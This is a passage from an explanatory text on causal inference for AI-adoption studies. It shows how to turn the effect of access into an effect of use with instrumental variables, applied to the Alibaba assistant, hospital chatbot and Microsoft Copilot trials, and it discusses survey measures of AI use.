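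A subtler failure occurs when people whom the researchers count as non-users get something from the tool anyway. A customer-service agent might read a suggested reply, learn from it what the customer's problem is, and then type an answer of her own. Heckman and colleagues analysed the same difficulty in job training, where many people who dropped out of a programme had already received some of its services. If a share p of the people with access are full users, and nobody in the control group is, the ratio gives

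effect on users + [(1 − p) ÷ p] × average effect on people counted as non-users

When p is 30%, the estimate is too large by 2.3 times the average benefit to non-users. This multiplier grows as recorded use falls.

**Monotonicity** means that access never makes anyone use the tool less (there are no "defiers"). It usually holds when the control group can't get the tool. It is less likely to hold when "use" covers any chatbot. For example, an employee who privately uses ChatGPT at home for half his work may stop using chatbots when his firm gives him an official licence, because the firm bans private tools and logs what he types into the official one.

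Defiers matter because their gains from using the tool reduce the estimated effect. Suppose that 30% of staff are compliers, who would each save one hour a week by using the tool, and 10% are defiers, who would each save three. Averaged over all staff, access saves 0.3 hours a week among compliers and loses 0.3 hours among defiers. The ITT effect and the ratio are therefore both zero, although the tool helps everyone who uses it.

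Monotonicity can also fail when managers decide who gets a tool. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme, one more generous than the other. Even if applicants are assigned to officials at random, the generous official may reject people whom the strict one would have accepted. Two managers who approve requests for AI licences by different criteria would create the same problem.

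Imbens and Angrist regard monotonicity as fundamentally untestable and say that researchers have to argue for exclusion case by case. In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1993, published in a journal in 1996), Angrist, Imbens and Rubin went on to study what happens when such conditions fail.

### The Alibaba experiment

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial at the Chinese company Alibaba that shows the whole conversion on real data. The trial studied customer-service agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, who answer written complaints about refunds, exchanges and deliveries, often in two or three chats at once. Alibaba built an assistant that showed them two lines of text, a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

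The experiment covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of them the assistant for four weeks, from 23 January to 19 February 2024. The researchers also had records from the four weeks before, so they could measure how each agent's work changed as well as compare the two groups.

They measured use as the share of an agent's chats in a day in which the agent sent a suggestion, edited or not. These daily shares averaged 28.7%, but the share across all chats pooled together was 21.5%, because agents used the assistant less on days with more chats. Use varied widely among agents with access, 17.9% of whom never used a suggestion and 6.2% of whom used one in every chat.

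Access to the assistant reduced the time agents took to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat, rather than in none, would reduce that time by 27.6%. Dividing 7.9% by 28.7% gives 27.5%, but the near match is a coincidence, because their calculation differs from this one in two ways.

First, the researchers analysed the logarithm of time, so they divided log effects rather than percentages. The effect of access is −0.082 in logs, and exp(−0.082) = 0.921, a fall of 7.9%. Second, they divided by the first stage from their regression, 0.254, rather than by average use. The regression also controls for each agent's own habits, the day and the previous day's workload, which probably explains why its figure is a little below 0.287. The division is then

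−0.082 ÷ 0.254 = −0.323

and exp(−0.323) = 0.724, a fall of 27.6%.

The same division reproduces their other results, apart from small differences due to rounding.

| Outcome | Effect of access | First stage | Access ÷ first stage | Reported effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem (log) | −0.082 | 0.254 | −0.323 | −0.323 |
| Length of chat (log) | −0.011 | 0.254 | −0.043 | −0.042 |
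| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 0.042 | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −0.012 | 0.228 | −0.053 | −0.054 |
| Customer returned within three days | 0.000 | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The estimated effect of use on customer ratings, 0.184, is the effect of access (0.042) divided by 0.228, not by the full-sample first stage of 0.254. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so on many days an agent received no ratings. Those days drop out of the analysis, leaving 97,354 of the original 126,365 agent-days, on which access raised use by 22.8 percentage points. Days with at least one rating tend to have many chats, and agents use the assistant less on such days. In a trial with several outcomes, each outcome needs a first stage calculated from the same observations as its effect of access.

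The effects are modest in absolute terms. Identifying a problem took about 36 seconds on average, so using the assistant in every chat would save roughly 10 seconds per chat, and chats lasted nearly eight minutes. Customers came back with the same problem just as often. Ni and colleagues suggest that this is because the assistant gave agents no new powers to solve it.

An effect of "full use" also extrapolates, because most of these agents did not use AI in every chat. It assumes that the saving is proportional to use, so that an agent who goes from using AI in 0% of chats to 25% gains as much as one who goes from 75% to 100%. Interpreting the ratio without that assumption requires a separate theory for use that varies by degree.

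### Checking for effects on people who never use the tool

Independence, relevance and monotonicity are easy to defend at Alibaba, because a random draw decided who had the assistant, the first-stage estimate is 36 times its standard error, and agents in the control group had no access to the assistant. Exclusion is harder to defend. Ni and colleagues argue that the suggestions appeared in a separate box and left the rest of the agents' work unchanged, but an agent who read a diagnosis and then typed her own reply counts as a non-user in that chat, even though reading the diagnosis can help her understand the case. In an anonymous survey five months later, about three quarters of both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked respondents agreed that the suggestions helped them in this way.

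The formula from Heckman and colleagues gives a sense of how much this could matter. With a first stage of 0.254, it multiplies the benefit to non-users by 0.746 ÷ 0.254, or about 2.9. If reading a suggestion without sending it shortened identification time by 2%, the effect of full use would be about 23% rather than 27.6%.

Ni and colleagues looked for such effects with a *placebo test*, a test on people for whom the effect should be zero. They estimated how much access changed the work of agents who had access to the AI but never used it, compared with the control group. If access matters only through use, these agents should show no change. None of the five estimates was statistically significant, which the researchers read as support for exclusion.

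| Outcome | Effect of access, all agents | Effect of access, agents who never used it (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem (log) | −0.082 | 0.010 (0.019) |
| Length of chat (log) | −0.011 | −0.008 (0.008) |
| Customer rating | 0.042 | 0.039 (0.030) |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −0.012 | −0.011 (0.008) |
| Customer returned within three days | 0.000 | −0.000 (0.003) |

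By this test, access on its own can't have produced most of the effect on identification time. The 95% confidence interval for agents who never used the assistant runs from about −0.03 to +0.05, far from the −0.082 found for all agents.

A non-significant result in a placebo test supports exclusion only if the test could have detected a violation large enough to matter, and for ratings this test could not reliably have done so. The estimate for agents who never used the assistant, 0.039, is almost as large as the effect of access on everyone, 0.042. Its confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.10, so the data are compatible with no direct effect or with one that explains the whole improvement. If access raised everybody's ratings by 0.039 without any use, only 0.003 would be left for use to explain, and the effect of full use would be about 0.01 points instead of 0.184. The same problem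 applies to the share of low ratings and the length of chats.

The test has two further limits. First, it compares agents who chose never to use the assistant with a control group that contains all kinds of agents, because nobody can identify the control agents who would also have ignored it. Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between the two groups, but not differences in how quickly they were improving. Second, agents who never sent a suggestion may not have read any either, so the test doesn't apply to agents who sent a quarter of the suggestions and probably read many of the rest.

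### Losses among top performers

Ratings improved on average, but the change varied widely between agents. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how much the average rating of agents with the assistant changed from the first four weeks to the second four.

| Earlier rating | Chats in which agents used a suggestion | Effect of access on rating | Effect of full use on rating | Change in rating, agents with access |
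|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | +2.14 | +0.80 |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.19 | +0.64 | +0.26 |
| Third | 21.9% | +0.08 | +0.32 | +0.14 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.02 | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | −1.51 | −0.16 |

The best-rated agents identified problems faster with the assistant but got worse ratings, and more of their customers came back within three days (0.9 percentage points more with access, and 4.1 with full use). Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. They estimate that full use slowed top agents' replies by 9.0% and increased the time they spent away from a chat while dealing with others by 26.9%, though the evidence for the 26.9% increase is weak. They found little support for other explanations, such as harder cases, worse suggestions or too much trust in the assistant.

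These losses matter to any firm that plans to give an assistant to its best staff, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the average results. An agent received only about 37 ratings in the four weeks used to form the groups, and individual ratings vary a great deal. Some agents therefore landed in the top fifth partly through luck, and their ratings would have fallen afterwards with or without AI. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, would also have raised the ratings of some agents in the bottom fifth.

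Comparing top agents with and without the assistant would remove the problem, because regression to the mean would affect both groups equally. Ni and colleagues describe their comparison this way, but the regression they report adjusts for day-to-day changes common to all agents and lists no separate adjustment for each fifth. The estimated effects of access are also close to the simple before-and-after changes in the last column, as one would expect if much of the regression to the mean remained in the estimates. It could also partly explain the slower replies, since agents with lucky ratings may also have had an unusually smooth month.

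Dividing the effect of access by the share of chats in which agents used the assistant magnifies any such error. The top fifth of agents used it in fewer than one in five chats on average, so the division multiplies their effect of access by more than five, giving a loss of 1.51 points on a five-point scale. That figure describes top agents who use the assistant in every chat, far more often than they actually did.

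### The hospital chatbot trial and its uncertainty

Take-up was lower still in the Chinese hospital trial described earlier, where patients used the chatbot before 17.1% of the visits with access (998 of 5,828). Chen and colleagues describe the effects of use as roughly five times the effects of access, but the multiple is closer to six (1 ÷ 0.171 = 5.8). The table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

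| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Patient received a prescription | −4.6 points (−5.8 to −3.4) | −26.7 points (−34.0 to −19.4) |
| Physician ordered a test | +2.7 points (1.1 to 4.3) | +16.1 points (7.1 to 25.1) |
| Patient returned within two weeks | −1.2 points (−2.6 to 0.2) | −7.0 points (−14.8 to 0.8) |
| Total cost of the visit, in yuan | −0.5 (−14.7 to 13.8) | −2.8 (−86.4 to 80.9) |

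As in the GitHub Copilot trials, the division widens each interval by about the same factor as it enlarges the estimate. Use could have cut prescriptions by anywhere from 19 to 34 percentage points.

The loss of precision matters most where a study finds no effect. The trial shows fairly convincingly that offering the chatbot changed the average cost of a visit, which was 206 yuan, by no more than about 7% in either direction. But for patients who used the chatbot, the cost could have fallen or risen by around 40%. "No effect on total cost" is a reasonable summary of the effect of access, but the trial is far too imprecise to support the same conclusion about use.

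Take-up is itself an estimate, which in principle adds uncertainty, but this hardly matters in practice when the trial is large and the first stage is clear. Heckman and colleagues found that ignoring this uncertainty made no important difference in an evaluation of job training with well over a thousand people in each demographic group. In the hospital trial, the first stage is about 34 times its standard error.

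Exclusion is a bigger worry. The hospital also sent patients with access a separate message encouraging them to use the chatbot before their visit. Even patients who ignored the chatbot might have been prompted by the message to think about what to ask the physician. Because 83% of visits with access involved no use, even a small effect of this kind would be magnified in the estimated effect of use. If the message alone lowered prescriptions by half a percentage point among those patients, it would account for about 2.4 of the 26.7 points credited to use. Most of that estimate would remain, but a half-point effect on return visits would account for a third of the estimated effect on that outcome.

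### Whom the result describes

In both trials the control group could not use the tool, so the compliers, the people a LATE describes, are those who used it when they had access. Chen and colleagues could therefore describe them. Other things being equal, men were 5.5 percentage points more likely than women to use the chatbot, and people in formal employment were more likely to use it than others. The chance of use fell by about 6 points with each additional ten years of age. The average patient was 45, and 44% of patients were farmers. The estimated 27-point fall in prescriptions therefore disproportionately reflects younger men with regular jobs, who are a minority of the hospital's patients.

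The trial does not show how the other 83% would respond to using the chatbot. If it would have no effect on them, getting every patient to use it would lower prescriptions by 4.6 points, the same as offering it. If they would respond as the users did, prescriptions would fall by 26.7 points. They might also respond more strongly, or in the opposite direction. A patient who distrusts chatbots might ignore the advice, and an older patient who takes several medicines might get more warnings and act on them.

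At Alibaba, too, the agents who used the assistant most were not typical. They had spent less time in the job, had lower earlier ratings and had been handling fewer chats at once. If the assistant helps weaker agents more, its effect is larger on those who took to it readily than on those who held back. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment ended. If a manager had then required everyone to use it, the agents who had previously refused might not have shown the 27.6% saving.

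The compliers can change while a trial is running, as they did in Microsoft's trial of GitHub Copilot. An estimate based on the first two weeks would describe developers who responded to a single email, while one based on data from March, after two reminders, would also include many who responded only after a second or third. The two estimates could differ even if the tool had not changed, because they would be averages over different people.

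## When use comes in degrees

Compliers use a tool because they have access to it, but some use it once a month and others all day. When use varies like this, each person has a potential outcome for every amount of use, and "the effect of use" could mean the difference between any two of them, rather than the single difference between using the tool and not using it.

A hypothetical worker, Dora, would average ten hours of email a week if she never used an AI assistant, 9.5 hours if she used it in one week out of five, 8 hours if she used it in four weeks out of five, and 7.9 hours if she used it every week. The first increase in use saves her half an hour, the second saves another hour and a half, and the last saves almost nothing. This is Dora's *dose-response*, the way the outcome changes as intensity of use rises. A colleague who starts with the emails that suit the assistant best might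 get most of his time savings at low intensity and little more from heavier use.

A lottery for licences produces only one difference in outcomes, so researchers can't use it to trace the whole of such a curve. Dividing that difference by a difference in use still gives an average, and econometricians have worked out which effects it averages.

### The average causal response

Suppose a lottery gives half the staff of a large office licences for an AI assistant, and nobody can use the assistant without a licence. Licence holders fall into three groups.

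| | Share of licence holders | Weeks in which they use it | Hours of email saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Light users | 50% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Regular users | 40% | 70% | 2.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | 38% | 1.25 |

The ITT effect is a saving of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.25 hours. Average use among licence holders is 38% of weeks. If we count use in steps of one tenth of the weeks, from 0 (never) to 10 (every week), a licence raises use by 3.8 steps on average. Dividing 1.25 by 3.8 gives a saving of about 0.33 hours per step.

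Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects in Models with Variable Treatment Intensity*, showed what this ratio measures. Write Sᵢ(1) for the step that person i reaches with access and Sᵢ(0) for the step without it. Access moves the person past step j if Sᵢ(0) is below j and Sᵢ(1) is at least j. The ratio is then

ITT effect ÷ difference in average use = Σⱼ wⱼ × Eⱼ

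where Eⱼ is the average effect of going from step j − 1 to step j among the people whom access moves past step j. The weight wⱼ is the share of people moved past step j, divided by the sum of those shares over all steps. They called this weighted average the *average causal response*. The result needs the same assumptions as the LATE, with monotonicity now meaning that access never makes anybody use the tool less, by any amount.

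In the example, access moves 90% of people past steps 1 and 2, 40% past steps 3 to 7, and nobody past steps 8 to 10, because nobody in the office uses the assistant that much. The first two steps therefore get 47% of the weight (1.8 out of 3.8), the next five get 53%, and the last three get none.

The formula weights people as well as ranges of use. A regular user passes seven steps and a light user two, so each regular user counts three and a half times as much. Regular users are 40% of the office but have 74% of the weight, and people who never open the assistant have none.

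A researcher can calculate the weights from records of use. For each level of use, the share of people whom the treatment moved to that level or higher is the share of the treatment group at or above it minus the corresponding share of the control group. At Alibaba, where the control group had no assistant, about 82% of agents with access used at least one suggestion, but only 6% used one in every chat. So the estimated effect draws on far more agents for the first few chats than for the last few.

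Angrist and Imbens used schooling as their example. American pupils could leave school at a certain age, so those born at some times of year had to stay a little longer than others. Comparing people by season of birth gives an estimate of the effect of a year of school on earnings, but the estimate mostly concerns pupils who would have left as soon as the law let them, and it has little bearing on the value of a university degree.

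Researchers often scale the result up to "full use", as Ni and colleagues did at Alibaba. In the example, ten steps at 0.33 hours each would make 3.3 hours. That is correct only if the curve is a straight line, at least on average, up to use in every week. Suppose regular users gain half an hour from the first two steps, as light users do, and another two hours from the next five, or 0.4 hours per step. Using the assistant every week would save them 3.7 hours if their gains continue at that rate, or 2.5 hours if their gains stop at step 7. The lottery results are consistent with both figures, and neither applies to light users, whose response to heavier use nobody has observed.

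### Coarsening bias

Another common approach is to choose a cut-off, count everyone above it as a user and everyone below it as a non-user, and calculate a LATE as if use were binary. The result is likely to be wrong, although it sounds easier to interpret than an average over steps.

If the office counts people as users only when they use the assistant in at least half the weeks, 40 percent of licence holders qualify, and the estimated effect of regular use is 1.25 ÷ 0.40, or about 3.1 hours. Regular users actually save 2.5 hours. The extra 0.6 hours comes from the light users, whose savings are part of the ITT effect even though the calculation assumes access had no effect on them. The formula from Heckman and colleagues for people wrongly counted as non-users gives the exact estimate, 2.5 + (0.50 ÷ 0.40) × 0.5 = 3.125 hours.

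Marshall (2016) named this problem in *Coarsening Bias* and explained it as a violation of the exclusion restriction, because access changes the outcome through light use that the yes-or-no measure leaves out. His example was the effect of schooling on voting Conservative in Britain, where replacing years of schooling with a yes-or-no measure of high school completion made the estimated effect about three times too large. His remedy is to keep the levels of use in the measure, even rough ones, and estimate an effect per unit.

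Andresen and Huber (2021), in *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments*, explain that the problem arises only when the instrument changes use among people who stay on the same side of the cut-off and those changes affect the outcome. Both conditions will usually hold when the instrument is a licence for an AI tool, since many people try a tool without coming to rely on it, and even occasional use can save some time.

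The bias can also be downwards. If light users lost 0.2 hours a week because they spent time learning the assistant and never got much from it, the ITT effect would be 0.9 hours and the cut-off estimate 2.25, below the true 2.5. When light and regular users are affected in the same direction, the estimate is always too large, and a higher cut-off credits the savings of more people below it to fewer users above it.

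Counting any amount of use as use avoids the problem in this office. The estimate is then 1.25 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.4 hours, which is what the average user saves at the amount of use they choose. This would not work in an office where people already have chatbots. Suppose 90% of staff already use one occasionally, and official licences lead them to use it more, saving half an hour each. The other 10% start using one because of the licence and save an hour each. The ITT effect is 0.55 hours, but the licence raises the share of people who use a chatbot by only 10 percentage points. The estimated effect of use is therefore 0.55 ÷ 0.10, or 5.5 hours, even though the people who started using a chatbot because of the licence save only one hour.

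### How people used Microsoft 365 Copilot

Dillon and colleagues had to choose between these definitions in their experiment. It ran between September 2023 and October 2024, soon after Microsoft put Copilot on sale, when no firm could buy more than 300 licences. Microsoft's marketing team recruited 66 firms, each of which agreed to give out at least 50 licences by lottery. The researchers assigned 3,684 workers to receive Copilot and 3,453 to continue without it. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which reviewed the paper for privacy but left decisions about the results to the researchers.

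Over 90% of the licence holders tried Copilot, but they used it in only 41% of weeks on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The share of licence holders using it each week peaked at 55% when the licences arrived and settled at around 37% in the last two months. Curiosity and the training sessions at some firms probably explain part of the early peak.

The firm a person worked for predicted use better than anything else in the data, with firm averages ranging from 6.3% to 75% of weeks. Industry accounted for less than a fifth as much of the variation between individuals as the firm did, with average use ranging from 27% of weeks in construction and manufacturing to 48% in telecommunications. Going from no colleagues with Copilot to the typical share of 11.9% was associated with a rise in use of less than one percentage point. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training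 and management explain much of the difference between firms, but they had no data on either. About 70% of the variation remained unexplained even after taking the firm, earlier work habits and colleagues' licences together.

A week of use could also involve different programs. Workers used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and chat, where it could summarise what people had said. Outlook, the email program, came second, and Word third. In firms with low use, Copilot users were more likely than users elsewhere to use it for email and less likely to use it in meetings.

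### What the licences changed

Because workers' habits vary a great deal, Dillon and colleagues measured how much each person's work changed after the lottery, then compared those changes between licence holders and other workers in the same firm. The table shows some results from the 2025 version of the paper, in hours per week unless stated otherwise, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Average before | Effect of a licence | Effect of use in at least half the weeks |
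|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email in Outlook | 11.65 | −1.29 (0.19) | −3.56 (0.44) |
| Working time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.18 | +1.44 (0.21) | +3.96 (0.52) |
| Time on email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 (0.06) | −0.83 (0.13) |
| Email conversations replied to (number) | 13.56 | −0.10 (0.12) | −0.24 (0.30) |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (0.05) | +0.19 (0.11) |
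| Time in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 (0.10) | +0.24 (0.21) |
| Hours from start to completion of a document written with colleagues | 288 | −42 (16) | −73 (28) |

Licence holders spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations as before. The time saving appeared in the first month and lasted through the study, although weekly use of Copilot fell by about a third after its peak. If much of the early use was idle experimenting, a week of use later in the study may have saved more time than an early one.

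Meetings did not get shorter, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. Dillon and colleagues think workers can change how they handle their own inbox but need colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. They looked for larger effects among workers with more colleagues who had Copilot and found no significant difference. The test was weak because even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of a person's close colleagues had a licence on average.

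Some of the time saved on email may reflect how the researchers measured it. They counted email time in sessions, which end only when 15 minutes pass without the person opening another email. If someone opens an email every ten minutes while writing a report, the whole morning can count as one email session. If she reads the same emails together at noon, the recorded time drops sharply, although reading them takes just as long. Copilot users gathered their email into fewer sessions. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but the recorded saving of 1.3 hours does not necessarily mean that workers spent that much less time on email.

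### From 1.3 hours to 1.4 or 3.6

The same experiment gives different estimates of the effect of use depending on who counts as a user. The estimate of 3.6 hours for regular users is the effect of a licence, 1.29 hours, divided by the difference between the groups in the share of regular users. The two published figures imply a difference of about 36 percentage points (1.29 ÷ 3.56). If any use counts, the difference is about 91 points, ignoring a few people in the control group who obtained licences, and the estimated effect is about 1.4 hours (1.29 ÷ 0.91).

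The method can go badly wrong if the cut-off is raised further. Only 1.6% of licence holders used Copilot every week. Counting only them as users would give a saving of about 80 hours a week (1.29 ÷ 0.016), yet people in the sample had been spending an average of under 12 hours a week on email.

The 3.6-hour figure rests on the same reasoning, and is right only if the lighter users, a little over half of all licence holders, saved no time on average. The next table shows how much time regular users would have saved under other assumptions about the lighter users' savings, if 36% of licence holders were regular users, 55% were lighter users and 9% never used Copilot.

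| Average saving of lighter users | Implied saving of regular users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 hours |
| 0.5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 0.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1 hour | 2.1 hours |
| The same as regular users | 1.4 hours |

The row for 0.8 hours roughly matches a linear effect, in which each additional week of use saves the same amount of time. Dividing the effect of a licence by average use, 1.29 ÷ 0.41, gives a saving of about 3.1 hours for someone who goes from never using Copilot to using it every week. If regular users used it in 75% of weeks on average, lighter users must have used it in about 25%, and a linear effect would have saved them 2.4 and 0.8 hours respectively. The published estimate of 3.6 hours for use in *at least half* the weeks is higher than the linear estimate for use in *every* week. Regular users could have saved that much if heavy use is disproportionately valuable,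 but coarsening bias would produce the same result even if the effect were linear.

The confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 2.7 to 4.4 hours, which excludes the values in three of the table's five rows. It accounts for chance in the lottery and in people's email, but it rests on the assumption that lighter users gained nothing.

The definition of a regular user also does not take into account which program people used Copilot in. Someone who had Copilot summarise a meeting in 60% of weeks but never used it for email counts as a regular user, while someone who used it only for email, in 40% of weeks, does not. The calculation may therefore treat some of the people who saved the most time on email as non-users.

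None of this affects the 1.3-hour estimate, which compares the groups as the lottery assigned them. Dillon and colleagues state the definition openly and note that the ITT effect is very close to the effect of any use. But the abstract and introduction give the 3.6-hour figure first, and a reader could easily take it as the time Copilot saves the people who use it.

### The 2026 revision

*American Economic Review: Insights* now lists the paper as forthcoming. In the revised version, Dillon and colleagues report a new main result, a saving of two hours a week, or 17%, among the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot. Their estimate for email outside working hours is 0.36 hours, down from 0.83 for regular users in the 2025 version. The new figures cover the second half of the six months, after people had time to get used to the tool.

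The headline estimate fell when the paper was revised, but the effect of a licence rose slightly. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a trade summary of the revised paper, reports the licence effect as about 1.4 hours a week, or 12%, compared with 1.3 hours in the earlier version.

| | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a licence | 1.3 hours | 1.4 hours |
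| Who counts as a user | People who used Copilot in at least half the weeks | The 80% who used Copilot in the second half |
| Effect of use | 3.6 hours | 2 hours |

The estimated effect of use fell by almost half because the revision counts many more people as users. Two hours is the better figure to quote for people who use Copilot, because the calculation credits the savings of any uncounted users to the counted ones, and the revision leaves fewer users uncounted. The figure is an average across users, however much they chose to use Copilot, and does not describe someone who relies on it every day.

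The revised numbers don't quite fit the simple formula. If 80% of licence holders and nobody in the control group had used Copilot, a saving of 1.4 hours from access would imply a saving of 1.75 hours from use, not two. A saving of two hours implies a difference in use of about 70 percentage points. Control workers who obtained licences could explain the gap, and rounding could explain part of it.

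### What would reveal the curve

One lottery is enough to estimate a straight line through zero, because its slope is the only unknown. A curve with a bend has at least two unknowns, so estimating it requires at least two sources of random variation in use, and they must move people through different ranges of use.

Researchers can randomise how strongly a firm encourages use. Suppose the office in the invented example adds a third group, which receives licences and weekly reminders with suggestions for using the assistant. The reminders raise light users' use from 20% to 70% of weeks and don't change anyone else's. Average use is then 63% of weeks, compared with 38% in the group with only licences. If average email time falls by a further 0.6 hours, the reminders have saved light users an average of 1.2 hours each, because light users are half the group.

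The first lottery could not have produced that number. Extrapolating along a straight line from its estimate of 3.3 hours saved at full use would have predicted a further saving of 0.8 hours from the reminders (0.25 × 3.3), so a firm that used this prediction to decide whether reminders were worth their cost would have overestimated the saving. The relevant comparison is between the second and third groups, because it involves the people whose use the reminders would change.

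Detecting a difference of 0.6 hours takes more than four times as many people in each group as detecting one of 1.25 hours, because the difference is less than half as large. The comparison also assumes that the reminders affect email only through use of the assistant, but a weekly message about handling email might well change people's habits by itself.

Encouragement works mainly on people who use a tool little. To study heavy use, a firm could randomly limit requests, for example by allowing some staff 50 a month and others 500. The lower limit would restrict only heavy users, so comparing the two groups would show the effect of those users' last few hundred requests. Where software handles work one item at a time, as at Alibaba, the firm could also switch the assistant on for a random quarter, half or three quarters of each agent's chats. This would vary how often each agent could use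 it without relying on persuasion, although an agent who learned something from a suggestion in one chat might apply it in the next.

Even with several random groups, an experiment does not fully separate the shape of the curve from differences between people. In the example, the reminders saved light users 1.2 hours as they went from using AI in 20% of weeks to 70%. If regular users' first steps saved as much time as light users' did, regular users gained two hours over the same range. The difference is then between people, but a researcher who saw only the average effects might attribute it to the range of use. To tell the two explanations apart, the experiment would have to move similar people through different ranges, or different people through the same range.

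The Copilot experiment contains something like several instruments, because each of the 66 firms held its own lottery and use differed so much between them. If time saved rose with use along the same straight line for every worker, a licence would have saved about 0.2 hours a week in the firm with the lowest use and 2.4 hours in the firm with the highest. But the average firm had only about 56 licence holders, and email time varied so much between workers that a simple comparison within one firm would have a standard error of about 1.3 hours. A researcher would therefore have to pool firms into groups with low, middling and high use. Within each group, the lottery would still justify comparing people with and without licences. High use was not randomly assigned to firms, though, and if Dillon and colleagues are right that training and management explain much of it, workers in those firms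 may also have got more out of each week in which they used Copilot.

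## Measuring use with surveys and software logs

Dillon and colleagues could choose among definitions of a Copilot user because they had a weekly log for every licence holder. Most researchers know much less about how much people use AI, and any error in measured use carries over into the estimated effect. If a firm's records capture only half of the extra use that licences cause, dividing the licences' effect by the recorded increase in use doubles the estimated effect of each unit of use. Researchers can measure use by asking people about it, tracking their web browsing, or reading the AI tools' logs.

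### How the definition moves a survey figure

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 63.5% had used generative AI at some point, whether for work or not, 51.8% had used it at some point for work, and 37.4% had used it for work in the previous week. A newspaper could accurately report any of the three as the share of Korean workers who use AI. The last two figures imply that more than a quarter of those who had ever used AI for work did not do so in the week before the survey, and some of them may have tried it once and given up.

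In the United States, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about AI since August 2024 in the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. They ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% said yes (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*), and 39.2% had used it for work in the previous week (The FRED Blog, *Does generative AI save time at work?*). The weekly figure is 87% of the broader one, compared with 72% in Korea. The Korean survey asks whether people have ever used AI, so its broader figure includes people who tried it and stopped. "Do you use" probably leaves them out, so the higher US percentage does not show that Americans are more likely to keep using AI.

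Polls of the general public can differ even more. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February 2026 that about half of American adults did not use chatbots at all. Three months later, *AI Usage in America* (SSRS, 2026) reported that 65% had used an AI platform in the past week. Three months of growth can hardly explain this gap, especially since the SSRS figure covers only one week of use and the Pew figure covers any use. SSRS reports use by platform, including Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, and respondents who see these names may count features of a search engine or messaging app that they would not call a chatbot.

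Readers also need to know which group a percentage describes. Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of adults, or about half of chatbot users, use chatbots daily. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) also puts daily use at about a quarter, but as a share of users rather than of all adults.

### From survey answers to hours of use

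*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) describes two questions about intensity of use in the Real-Time Population Survey. People who used AI for their job in the previous week say whether they used it on one workday, more than one, or every workday. They then say how long they actively used it on those days: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

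Suppose someone who works 40 hours over five days says she used AI on "more than one workday" and for "15 minutes to an hour" on each of those days. She used AI for at least half an hour that week (two days at 15 minutes) and at most four hours (four days at an hour). The researchers take the midpoint, 2.25 hours, or 5.6% of her working time, but the true share could be from about 1% to 10%.

Averaging over thousands of people does not remove this uncertainty, because nobody knows where in each bracket the answers tend to fall. The published abstract of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts the share of US work hours assisted by AI in late 2024 at between 1% and 7%. The midpoint series was about 4.1% then and rose to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. In computer and mathematical occupations it reached 15.1%. The database prints that last figure to ten decimal places, which is more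 precision than the brackets support. The rise is more trustworthy than the level, since the brackets stayed the same and any tendency to answer near the top or bottom of a bracket may have stayed the same too.

In the appendix to that paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming compare their November 2024 answers with those from a sample surveyed by a different company a month later. In the first sample, 37% of people who used AI for work spent an hour or more on it on the days they used it, and 20% spent less than 15 minutes. In the second, the figures were 39% and 20%. The questions evidently give stable results in different samples, but respondents in both answered the same questions from memory, so the two sets of answers could share the same errors.

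### Memory, concealment and the order of questions

Few people track how many minutes they spend with a chatbot, and short exchanges are easier to forget than a long, frustrating session. Suh and Oh tried to limit these recall errors by starting with the hours people had actually worked and the tasks they had done, then asking how AI had changed the time each task took.

Asking about one recent week makes the answer easier to remember but can misclassify people whose use varies from week to week. An accountant who uses AI only at the end of each month will look like a non-user in most weeks. Such errors largely cancel out in a national average, because other people's heavy weeks fall in the survey week, but they can badly distort a ranking of individuals by how much they use AI.

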